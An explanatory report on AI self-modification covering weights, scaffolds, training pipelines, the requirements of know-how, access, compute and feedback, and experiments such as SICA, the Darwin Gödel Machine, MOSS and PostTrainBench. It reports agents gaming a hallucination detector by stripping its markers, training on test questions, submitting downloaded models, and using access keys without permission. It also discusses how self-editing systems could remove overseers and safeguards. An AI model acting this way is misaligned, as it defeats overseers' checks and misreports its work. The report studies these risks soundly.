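# Machine learning knowledge and access to weights, code, compute and training in AI self-modification risk

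## What an AI system needs in order to change itself

In artificial intelligence, self-modification is a change a system makes to its own instructions, code or learned parameters, or to the process that trains it. The idea is much older than any machine capable of it. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that programmers should build something like a child's mind and then educate it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each one could build a stronger successor. Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the field in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* and found no working example of what Good described. By 2026 researchers were giving language models the code that runs them and asking the models to improve it.

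Developers release an AI system after testing it and deciding that it is safe enough. If the system can then alter itself, its abilities may no longer match the ones they tested, and the change might remove a safeguard that made the release acceptable.

### Weights, scaffold and training pipeline

Most current systems are built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine how the model responds to a given input. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. They can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, usually for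 a particular use.

Running a finished model uses its weights to turn a request into an answer but, unlike training, doesn't change them. A chatbot that has answered a million questions has learned nothing lasting from them unless its developers have trained it on the conversations.

Around the model sits ordinary software, which supplies the instructions, keeps notes between tasks, runs the tools and decides when a job is finished. This is the scaffold (some authors say "harness"). Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps, as a pair:

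$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at time $t$ and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold, which consists of instructions $p_t$, memory $m_t$, tools $\mathcal{T}_t$ and control logic $g_t$. A lasting change to either one is a change to the system. Information held only in the agent's working memory does not count, because it normally disappears when the task ends. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes a model that rereads its draft and fixes an error from an agent that rewrites its own codebase, although people call both "self-improving".

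The training pipeline consists of the data, code, scoring and computing jobs that produce or update the weights. An edit to the pipeline affects the system only after a training job runs and produces new weights.

### Modification, improvement and recursion

Self-modification doesn't always improve a system. Yampolskiy gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to hide from detection software but get no better at anything. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system better at some measured task, and it is recursive if the system also gets better at improving itself. In Yampolskiy's view, buying more memory isn't recursive, because the system runs faster without getting better at making the next improvement. Engineering a faster type of memory could be. Self-improvement also doesn't become recursive just by being repeated. A program that speeds up other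 programs might, when run on its own code, gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

The term "recursive self-improvement" has since been used more loosely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies it to any process in which a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications and continues with the revised version. Taken literally, this includes a system that makes itself steadily worse. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a more precise test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), an early experiment, the language model GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote the code that called it. Zelikman and colleagues described this system as not completely recursive because the underlying model stayed the same.

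Good's argument doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. Yampolskiy calls such mixed arrangements indirect recursive improvement.

### Four requirements

To change itself successfully, an AI system needs know-how, write access to what it is changing, compute (computing power) and a feedback signal, meaning a score or test that shows whether the change helped.

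The best evidence on know-how comes from *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026). Four language models each started with the same 49-line scaffold, which held a few sentences of instructions, one tool for running commands and a simple loop. In each of five rounds, a model worked through 60 tasks, read the complete records and scores, and then edited the scaffold that was running it. The models' weights stayed frozen. On tasks not used in the editing, GLM-5.3's final scaffold scored 5.26 points higher than the original, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 4.95 points higher. GLM-5.3-Flash, the weaker model of its family, gained 1.93 points, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is weaker than Sol, ended with a scaffold that scored lower than the original.

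Luna had the same write access, training tasks and kind of feedback as the others. Xu repeated the experiment only for Sol, so Luna's decline is a single result, but a lack of skill seems the most likely explanation. That skill seems to involve more than coding ability. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which compares models that edit their own scaffolds, emphasizes diagnosis, because a strong coder can still make poor edits if it misreads why the scaffold failed. Some of this knowledge can also come from outside the model. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026), weak models tended to drift when they revised their own written instructions from run records alone, but they held their gains once researchers gave them a fixed guide to common failures.

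Luna was able to change itself but lacked the know-how to make the change helpful. A lack of know-how provides only limited safety, because a clumsy edit can still delete a safeguard.

To change part of itself, an AI system needs write access to that part, which requires both an affordance and permission to use it. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the system's surroundings through which it can act, such as a file system or a training tool. The permission must cover the relevant kind of use, since many systems may read a file but not alter it. In the STOP experiment, GPT-4 had write access to the code that called it and improved that code. It had no write access to its own weights, so it could not have changed them however skilled it was at rewriting code. Xu set a similar limit within the software. A fixed interface called the model and recorded each run, and a checking step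 rejected any new version that changed anything beyond the scaffold.

Frozen weights can give false reassurance because the system may still change a good deal. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of programs that the same model produces.

A shortage of compute rules out some self-changes but hardly limits others. A system that understood training perfectly and could edit all of its training code still could not pre-train a leading model on one ordinary server. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller changes cost far less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its large models for about $10,000, and editing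 a scaffold takes little more than the compute to run the model and test the result.

The classic case of missing feedback is EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. It stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could rewrite and test, so it had write access and some know-how. Ren and colleagues, following a 1987 analysis by Jürgen Schmidhuber, attribute much of its practical success to the user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules. On its own, the program had no reliable way to tell better rules from worse ones. Language models have shown a similar weakness. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites 2024 work by Huang and colleagues in which models that revised their own reasoning without an outside check often made it worse. Those models are now several generations old, and current ones may well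 do better.

These requirements can partly substitute for one another. Xu's procedure kept any edit that left the scaffold working, regardless of its effect on scores. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that accepts an edit only if the pass rate does not fall. Performance rose in all nine pairings of model and benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks). A rule like that would probably have rejected much of what Luna wrote, so testing and the compute to run it can make up for some lack of skill. At the extreme, a system could try every possible program up to a certain length and keep one that is provably better. That takes almost no insight, but Yampolskiy notes that it is not computationally feasible.

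### Where knowledge and access sit

Sharkey and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, offer a way to keep these factors apart. They wanted to know what an auditor should inspect, so they started from the effects an AI system has on the world and worked backwards through the causes. In forward order, the central part of their chain runs:

training data and compute → learning → internal structure → absolute capabilities and propensities → available affordances → behaviour → effects on the world

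Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances whatever. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities lie in between, and include whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from where it stands. In set notation:

$$\text{contextual} \subseteq \text{reachable} \subseteq \text{absolute}$$

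Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this with a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Addition is a reachable capability for the model because it could find an online calculator, but it is not a contextual capability.

Machine learning knowledge is part of a system's absolute capabilities and comes mainly from its training data. Write access, compute and any outside test the system can run are available affordances. If a model could write a correct fine-tuning script for itself, changing its own weights is among its absolute capabilities. The change is not among its contextual capabilities if the model cannot open the weight files or has nothing to run the script on. It is still reachable if the model could get what it lacks, perhaps by persuading an administrator or by finding a flaw in the software that confines it.

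Removing knowledge shrinks the absolute set, and removing access shrinks the contextual set. The reachable set depends on both, and here the two are harder to separate. Sharkey and colleagues treat capabilities and affordances as independent dimensions, yet they also describe a very capable system that can only communicate with researchers through a terminal. Such a system might use its capabilities to gain access, by manipulating the researchers into connecting it to the internet. Access can also add capabilities. A model with no skill at cyberattacks may acquire some if its instructions include the documentation for attack software, and a searchable database can have the same effect. A system that can look up machine learning papers has, for practical purposes, some of the knowledge in them.

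Propensities, a system's tendencies to do one thing over another, belong to the same link of the chain as absolute capabilities, but a system might have the skill and access to rewrite itself and never do so. Sharkey and colleagues expect tendencies to be harder to establish than abilities, since one demonstration proves an ability, while showing a tendency requires a representative sample of situations. That is a good reason to look for restrictions that work regardless of the system's tendencies.

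General machine learning knowledge, found in textbooks and papers, includes how training adjusts weights, how to set up a fine-tuning job and what tends to go wrong. A system's knowledge of its own design and location is more specific, and includes what kind of network it is, how its scaffold fits together, which machine holds its weights and which account has permission to change them. Zhang and colleagues argue that complete self-modification requires a system to recover and modify an adequate description of its own relevant structure, though not necessarily a copy of every weight. They base this on John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which carried a description of itself on a tape, and they find no evidence that current language models have complete access to themselves.

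An AI system needs much less to change only part of itself. Each editing session gave Xu's models the source code of their own scaffold, so they did not have to work out its design by introspection. A model that learned nothing about its scaffold in training can find out how it works by reading a file, so this knowledge depends more on the model's access than on what it has learned.

### A chemistry system

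A hypothetical AI system for materials chemistry illustrates the problem. It is domain-restricted, meaning that its developers trained it for one field and use it only there. Researchers give it a target, such as a solid that conducts lithium ions well at room temperature. It proposes compounds and writes code to simulate them, which the laboratory's computers run. The researchers read the results and decide which compounds to make. The system's weights stay fixed during this work.

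This system writes programs that run on real machines, and people act on what it produces, though nobody built it to do AI research. Its developers could leave machine learning out of its training data as far as possible, so that it would not know how to alter a model. They could also prevent any code it writes from accessing its weights, its scaffold and the training pipeline. Each measure would make the system less useful or take effort to implement. Which of them lowers the risk of self-modification more, and does either make the other unnecessary?

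## What can be changed: instructions, surrounding code, weights and training

With write access, a system like the one in the chemistry laboratory could change the text it works from, the code that runs it, its weights, and the process that trains it. Ren and colleagues sort the published methods into changes to the scaffold, meaning the text and code around the model, and changes to the weights. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse. Weight changes are slower but more stable, and they spread what the system has learned across many tasks. Most of the experiments fit this pattern, although cheaper fine-tuning has narrowed the difference.

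### Instructions and memory

Text is the easiest thing for a system to change. Many scaffolds store instructions, notes from earlier tasks and "skills" (written procedures for recurring jobs) as ordinary files, and copy them into the model's input when a task needs them. Suppose the chemistry system adds a line to its notes warning that a certain simulation program fails on compounds containing lanthanum. The system will read that line in later tasks and behave differently until somebody deletes it, though its weights have not changed. Writing the line takes a few seconds of running the model, and restoring the previous version of the file undoes the change.

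Written instructions are a fairly weak way to change a system. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOSS* that an added instruction works only if the model reads it and complies every time. Instructions pile up over weeks of use, and the model then gives less attention to each one. An instruction also can't fix a bug in the software that routes messages or runs the tools. These limits apply to safety rules too. A rule that exists only in the instructions depends on the model's compliance, and a system that can edit its instructions can delete the rule.

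### The code of the scaffold

An edit to the scaffold's code takes effect whenever the program runs, whether or not the model takes the edit into account. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) asked an agent called SICA to improve its own Python code. The first version could open and overwrite files, run commands and call on helper agents. In each round, the researchers' program scored the current version on a set of tasks. Half of the overall score came from accuracy, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed. The best version so far then reviewed the records of all earlier versions, chose an improvement and wrote the next version. The weights of the underlying language models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change.

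After 14 rounds, SICA's accuracy had risen from 17% to 53% on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects in which automated tests check whether a fix works. However, the version from round 13 scored 27%, down from 44% for the one before it. With only 50 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so much of the change from one version to the next could be chance, but the overall rise is too large to be explained that way.

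Much of the improvement seems to have come from better tools. At first SICA could only change a file by rewriting all of it, so it wrote itself an editor that replaces a few lines at a time. Later it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. SICA barely improved on contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where tools like these matter less. One of its models, o3-mini, scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science when working alone, while the starting agent built around it averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude scaffolding can interrupt the reasoning of a model that already reasons well.

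The whole run cost about $7,000. At least $3,000 of that went to testing 16 versions, each of which had to attempt more than 100 problems at roughly $2 per problem. At this layer, testing an edit can easily cost more than making it.

SICA also had an overseer, a separate model that checked about every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck in a loop or had strayed from its task, and could cancel its work. The overseer's code was part of the code SICA could edit. A system with write access to its whole scaffold can therefore change any safeguard in it.

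The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50% by modifying its agents' code while the underlying model stayed frozen. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The Darwin version tests changes instead of proving that they will help. It keeps a growing archive of agents and lets many of them produce modified offspring, because a mediocre agent sometimes has a very good descendant. In a side experiment, the researchers asked it to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code looked for.

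Both experiments ran on small research scaffolds. MOSS applies the same idea to OpenClaw, a much larger agent program that people use through Slack, Discord and other channels. MOSS collects conversations that went badly and has a coding agent diagnose the cause, plan a fix and write it. It then tests the modified program on the failed tasks in temporary copies isolated from the live system. If the results improve, MOSS asks the user for permission to install the new version.

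Cai and colleagues demonstrated this on four auditing tasks, with the approval step set to automatic. One round of changes raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.61 out of 1 without changing the model, DeepSeek V3.2. The edit deleted one line of code and added 177, including a check that runs before each tool call and blocks a certain way of bundling commands together. This check made the system more restricted, but a developer would also put a rule against dangerous commands in the code that runs before each tool call, and the same kind of edit could remove that rule.

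MOSS has an unusually careful procedure for undoing changes. After an installation, a separate program tests the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Unless the new version passes three times in a row, the program restores the last version known to work, which it looks up in its own record rather than in the request that started the installation. But these tests only check that the software is running and responding, so they would not detect a missing safeguard. MOSS also doesn't replace the user's conversations, the agent's memory or its passwords, which carry over from one version to the next. Anything that a faulty version wrote into the agent's memory would presumably remain after the program restored the old code.

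### Weights

A system that changes its weights through training doesn't usually write the weights. It writes training examples, or a script that collects them, and a training algorithm works out the new numbers. (Agents have also edited weights directly, without training.)

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a simple case. A language model read a passage of text and wrote a list of statements that follow from it. A program then fine-tuned the model on the passage and those statements, and the researchers tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, taught the model to write statements that led to better answers. Fine-tuning on the passages alone gave 33.5% correct answers. Adding the model's own statements raised this to 47.0%, slightly higher than with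 statements written by the larger GPT-4.1. But after fine-tuning on one passage after another, the model did worse on questions about the earlier ones.

In SEAL, the model had no access to its weight files. It produced only text, but the researchers had built a pipeline that trained the model on that text, which changed its weights.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) directly compares scaffold changes with weight changes. In its system, one model does the task and another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the records and decides what to change. The model that does the task is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and alter. Claude can rewrite that model's scaffold or start a training job on its weights. In each of three tasks, Claude worked on the scaffold until progress stalled and then turned to the weights.

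| Task | Start | Best with scaffold changes only | Best after weight changes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a program for graphics chips (runtime in microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up noisy data on gene activity in single cells (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

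Training helped on all three, but these figures probably overstate how much. Hebbar and colleagues describe scoring the model's training attempts on the legal task's test cases, so some of the gain on that task may come from fitting to the test. The abstract of *SIA-W*, which appears to describe the same project, gives similar gains for the legal and biological tasks but a runtime reduction of only 19% on the graphics-chip task, where the table implies 92%. The weight changes also came last and used additional compute, and no comparison gave the scaffold the same extra resources.

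Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training gives a model knowledge of its field "that no prompt or scaffold can instil". Their biology result is an odd example of this, because the improvement came from two lines of code that any scaffold could contain. The lines round the estimated counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The model wrote them only after training, which is a real difference, but someone who knew the field could have told it to do so in a sentence.

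SIA is also only partly self-modifying, because the model that selects the modifications, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stays the same. The system therefore does not get better at improving itself through changes to that model.

### What it takes to fine-tune a model

The amount of memory needed to change a model's weights is a good indication of who could do it. A model with 27 billion weights is small enough for a university laboratory to run. Each weight normally takes up 2 bytes, so the model fills 54 GB.

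Full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, needs much more. Training with Adam, the standard algorithm, commonly takes 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 for the weight
- 2 for its gradient, which tells the algorithm which way to move the weight and how strongly
- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 for two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares

That comes to 27 billion × 16 bytes, or 432 GB.

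Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) avoids most of this. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer of the network stores its weights as a table, $W$, and the method replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. With a width of 32, the value used in SIA, $B$ and $A$ together hold 320,000, which is 1.3% as many. Only those need gradients and running averages.

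| Job | Memory for a model with 27 billion weights |
|---|---|
| Running it | 54 GB |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, with an addition 1% of the model's size | about 58 GB |
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | about 430 GB |

Training must also store intermediate results, whose size depends on how much text it processes at once. Even so, the first two jobs can fit on a single 80 GB graphics chip, which rents for around $3 an hour. The third needs at least six. A laboratory that can run a model of this size can therefore usually fine-tune it on the same machine, and a lack of compute would not stop an AI system there from doing so.

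Training a model from scratch takes tens of thousands of chips and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than fine-tuning. The difference comes mostly from the amount of text. For a model of a given size, computation grows in proportion to the amount of training text, so pre-training on 10 trillion words takes about a million times as much computation as fine-tuning on 10 million.

Fine-tuning is easy to undo if someone has kept the original model. A low-rank addition can be stored in a separate file, about half a gigabyte in this example, and removing it restores the old model exactly. To undo full fine-tuning, the operator needs a saved copy of all 54 GB. It is harder to notice that fine-tuning has caused a problem. In an afternoon, a reviewer could read the 177 lines that MOSS added to OpenClaw, but comparing two sets of weights yields hundreds of millions of numbers or more.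 Nobody can tell by reading them whether the model has lost a safeguard, so the developers have to test it again.

### The training process

In an ordinary training run, only the weights change. Before the run starts, engineers choose the data, the objective (the score that training is meant to improve), the rule for updating the weights, and the architecture (how the network's parts fit together). doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes experiments in which a coding agent could change any of these while a network was still learning.

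The agent reads the network's internal signals, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and writes a short program to supply it. It then inserts the program into the network as an extra layer, which the AI company doubleAI calls a code layer. Ordinary training then continues and determines, among other things, how much the network relies on the new layer. In one experiment, a network learned to carry out classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but failed on the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised its accuracy on those sizes from 33% to 79%.

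In the last experiment, doubleAI used a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as the agent and had it improve its own network. A code layer that takes the model's internal signals as input helped raise its accuracy on two mathematics contests from 64% to 71%. Contests like these have only a few dozen problems, so the gain is only a handful of problems. The experiment is still one of the clearest cases so far of a model changing its own network rather than its scaffold or another model.

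A code layer doesn't fit neatly into either of Ren and colleagues' groups. Like a scaffold, it is code that a person can read. But it sits inside the network, where checks on the scaffold would miss it and a comparison of the old weights might too. It may also be hard to remove once the other weights have adjusted to it during training. The safe way to reverse the change is to go back to a copy saved before the agent inserted the layer and repeat the training from there. For a leading model, that could mean losing weeks of training on a very large number of chips.

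### Agents that train other models

There is much more evidence on agents that train another, smaller model. This takes the same skills as self-modification, and it would become self-modification if the agent were working on its own weights or its successor's.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small model fresh from pre-training, a test to improve it on, a single graphics chip, internet access and ten hours. The agents got no starting code or training data. The study used four models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and medical advice. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3% in a little over nine hours. It cut its training data to a tenth after the first attempt ran out of time, and fixed a problem with a missing file.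 Running Opus cost $4.62 in fees, and renting the chip costs up to $30 per run.

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain was probably superficial, because the untrained models often failed only by answering in the wrong format. The untrained models scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues simply showed them a few worked examples.

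Scores have risen quickly since then. By November, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2% with OpenAI's standard scaffold, and GLM-5.2 reached 39.0% with a purpose-built one. On the tool-use test, the purpose-built scaffold scored 92%, compared with 85% for the official versions. However, the developers of the official versions were aiming for generally capable models, while an agent in PostTrainBench only has to do well on one test at a time.

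Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and handing it in as their own work. Some found access keys for paid AI services and used them to generate training data. In this report's terms, the keys were an affordance that the agents had no permission to use.

The scores show less clearly what the agents lack. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and separated strategy (the choice of training method, data source and stages) from execution (tasks such as fixing bugs and adjusting settings). The agents were good at execution, but they changed strategy in only 74 (2.1%) of the 3,557 cases in which they followed one training attempt with another. Their strategy also depended more on the agent than on the task. Whatever the test, Claude Code usually began by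 retraining all of the weights, and Codex with a method that takes less compute, such as LoRA.

Lim and colleagues then tried to find out why, in experiments with Claude Opus 4.6. They first gave it a journal for its results, a library of training recipes and a second agent to review its progress. With this help, Opus closed 75% of the gap between the untrained model and the official version, up from 49% without it. But it still kept to its original plan, following all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. More computing time for reasoning mostly led to further refinements of that plan.

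Next, the researchers copied a run at its midpoint and told the agent to switch to a particular alternative strategy. The redirected run beat the agent's own continuation on all three tests, by up to 17 points. When the researchers asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming another one, it reaffirmed its plan every time. So the agent could carry out a different strategy and had been told about several, but it switched only when the researchers chose one for it.

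This weakness may be temporary. Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 partly because newer models, including Claude Fable 5, gave erratic results or trained on the test questions. *TrainExplorer* describes a scaffold that changed strategy in 37.5% of cases, against 9.5% for Claude Code with the same model (the two studies may not count changes in the same way). Before it starts, the scaffold lists possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. It then changes one component at a time to isolate the effect of each change. On one of the small models, the full scaffold scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the planning step that uses the library. Organised access to the literature seems to have helped GLM-5.2 even though the model presumably already had a good deal of machine learning knowledge. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes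 a more lasting approach, in which RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of practice tasks so that developers can train the skill of post-training into a model's weights.

Changes to a training pipeline can last longer than any other kind. A note or an edited tool affects one system, and fine-tuned weights affect the copies made from them. A flaw in the pipeline's data or scoring code can affect every model developers train with it until someone finds the flaw, and correcting it doesn't fix the models already trained.

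### When self-changes preserve the ability to learn

In all of these experiments, the system or its operators kept changes that raised a score on a limited set of tests. A long series of such changes can raise the score while making the system worse at new tasks. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) derives a condition that rules this out.

In their setting, a learner sees labelled examples and chooses from a set of rules for labelling new ones. Self-modification can enlarge this set. The important property of the set is its flexibility, which they measure by its VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way.

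Suppose the examples are points on a line, and each rule is a polynomial that labels a point "plus" where its value is positive and "minus" where it is negative. Polynomials of degree 1 can label two points in all four possible ways, but they can't label three points plus, minus, plus, because a straight line changes sign at most once. Their VC dimension is therefore 2, and for polynomials of degree $d$ it is $d+1$. Once the VC dimension is as large as the number of examples, some rule may fit them perfectly even if the labels are random, so a good fit is no longer evidence that the rule will work on new data.

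Suppose the learner can raise the degree of its curve by one whenever this improves its fit. Every step looks like progress, because a more flexible curve can always fit at least as well as the old one. If nothing limits the degree, the learner can adopt rules so flexible that no amount of data is guaranteed to be enough.

The first theorem makes this exact. Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$ be every rule in every set that the learner could arrive at, given the way it decides which changes to accept. Then learning remains possible if and only if

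$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K \quad \text{for some finite } K.$$

"Possible" means that with enough examples the learner will very probably find a rule close to the best available, wherever the data come from. The condition applies to all the rules the learner could reach, taken together, so it isn't enough for each version to look reasonable separately. Adjusting the speed of training usually doesn't change this set of rules, but adding layers, tools or a searchable memory may enlarge it.

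The second theorem gives a procedure for staying within the limit, which Wang and colleagues call the Two-Gate rule. Before any changes begin, someone fixes a ceiling $K$ and a set of rules that respects it, and puts aside $n$ validation examples that the learner does not train on. A change must then pass both gates:

1. The new version's error on the validation examples is lower than the old version's by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$.
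2. All the rules that the change makes available belong to the set fixed in advance.

Here $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and $\varepsilon$ is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one:

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that this bound fails. The old version's error might really be lower than measured by $\varepsilon$, and the new version's might be higher by $\varepsilon$. A measured improvement of $2\varepsilon + \tau$ therefore leaves a true improvement of at least $\tau$. It follows that the series of changes must come to an end. If the true error starts at 30%, the best achievable is 10% and $\tau$ is 2 points, the learner can accept at most ten changes.

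The first gate is very hard to pass. The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, then with $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 validation examples, $\varepsilon$ is about 3.6 points, and a change would have to lower the measured error by more than 7 points. With 50 examples, the number of SWE-bench problems SICA used, the required improvement would be over 100 points, so the gate would reject every change. SICA's gains may well be real, but 50 examples are too few to support a guarantee this general.

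The theorem covers the worst case, and actual systems often do better. Large neural networks are flexible enough to fit random labels on their training data, yet they usually generalise well. A system that breaks the condition loses the guarantee but may still learn well. Wang and colleagues also assume that all the data come from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of a deployed agent. The rule protects only accuracy, so a change that deleted a safeguard could pass both gates if it also lowered the error.

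The Two-Gate rule's guarantee also depends on the gates staying in force. A system trying to raise its score has a reason to loosen whatever rejects its changes, and it may do so if it has write access to the gates. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having something outside the system enforce them, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the same limit. The last option needs a further check on whoever or whatever applies that requirement, a problem they don't claim to have solved. Xu's experiment used outside enforcement, so the models could rewrite their scaffold but not the step that checked their edits, whereas SICA's overseer had no such protection.

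## Editing weights directly: how much skill matters once access is granted

In most experiments so far that changed weights, a training algorithm chose the new values, and the AI system supplied only data, code or a goal. In November 2026 several groups of researchers instead gave a language model write access to a network's weights, barred it from training anything, and let it work out which weights to change. One group gave the same access to models of four sizes, so its results can show how much depends on the model's skill.

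### How one model repaired another

At MIT, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. The smaller model has 0.8 billion weights and a known fault: while reasoning, it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*

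Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, or about 130,000 numbers. The model's mathematics score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%. The edit also raised the model's score for following instructions from 21% to 62%.

The method relies on the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that the model holds for each token it processes. In Qwen3.5-0.8B the list has 1,024 entries, and each layer adds its own output to it. When the model is looping, the hidden state shifts in a consistent direction. Astra wrote a few short texts with and without repetition and compared the hidden states that the model produced on each kind. In the simplest version of this technique, the direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

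$$u = \frac{\bar h_{\text{loop}} - \bar h_{\text{normal}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{loop}} - \bar h_{\text{normal}} \rVert}$$

Suppose a layer turns its input $x$ into the output $Wx$. The following edit makes the layer add less along $u$:

$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^{\top}W, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W'x = Wx - \alpha\,(u \cdot Wx)\,u$$

The product $u \cdot Wx$ measures the output's component along $u$, and $\alpha$ is the share of that component to remove. If the output is $(3, 4)$, the direction is $(1, 0)$ and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new output is $(1.5, 4)$. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the component changes sign. Astra applied this kind of edit to selected weights in two layers, which, according to Barry, reversed what they add along the loop direction.

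### What the critics dispute

Takehi and colleagues described the result as language models "natively" reading and writing weights, and predicted that models would soon replace training algorithms. Several researchers objected within days.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, separated the experiments by what Astra could use in each. Astra worked from the raw numbers alone in only three, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. It wrote Python programs whenever it worked on a language model, and for the Qwen repair it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that some of the results rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

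In one comparison from Honnibal's table, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to pick out a version of Gemma 3, a small Google model, that had learned to flatter its users. Astra failed when it used Python without running the model, but was right three times out of three when it could see which words the model attended to in up to 16 texts. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a very skilled system needs to observe a language model running before write access to its weights is of much use.

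ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, written with three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, identifies the Qwen repair as a form of activation steering. Steering usually leaves the weights alone and adds something to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$h' = h + c\,u$$

Researchers choose the direction $u$ from examples of the behaviour they want more or less of, and $c$ sets the strength of the push. Astra's edit also pushes along a fixed direction, but the strength depends on what the model is processing. ZhiW and colleagues improved the edit by training a "sensing vector" that determines the strength. They also credit Astra with one good decision, building the direction from short invented texts; using Qwen's real answers worked substantially worse.

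If steering a model has the same effect as editing its weights, locking the weight files protects less than it seems to. A system that can change the software that runs the model could add steering there without touching the weights.

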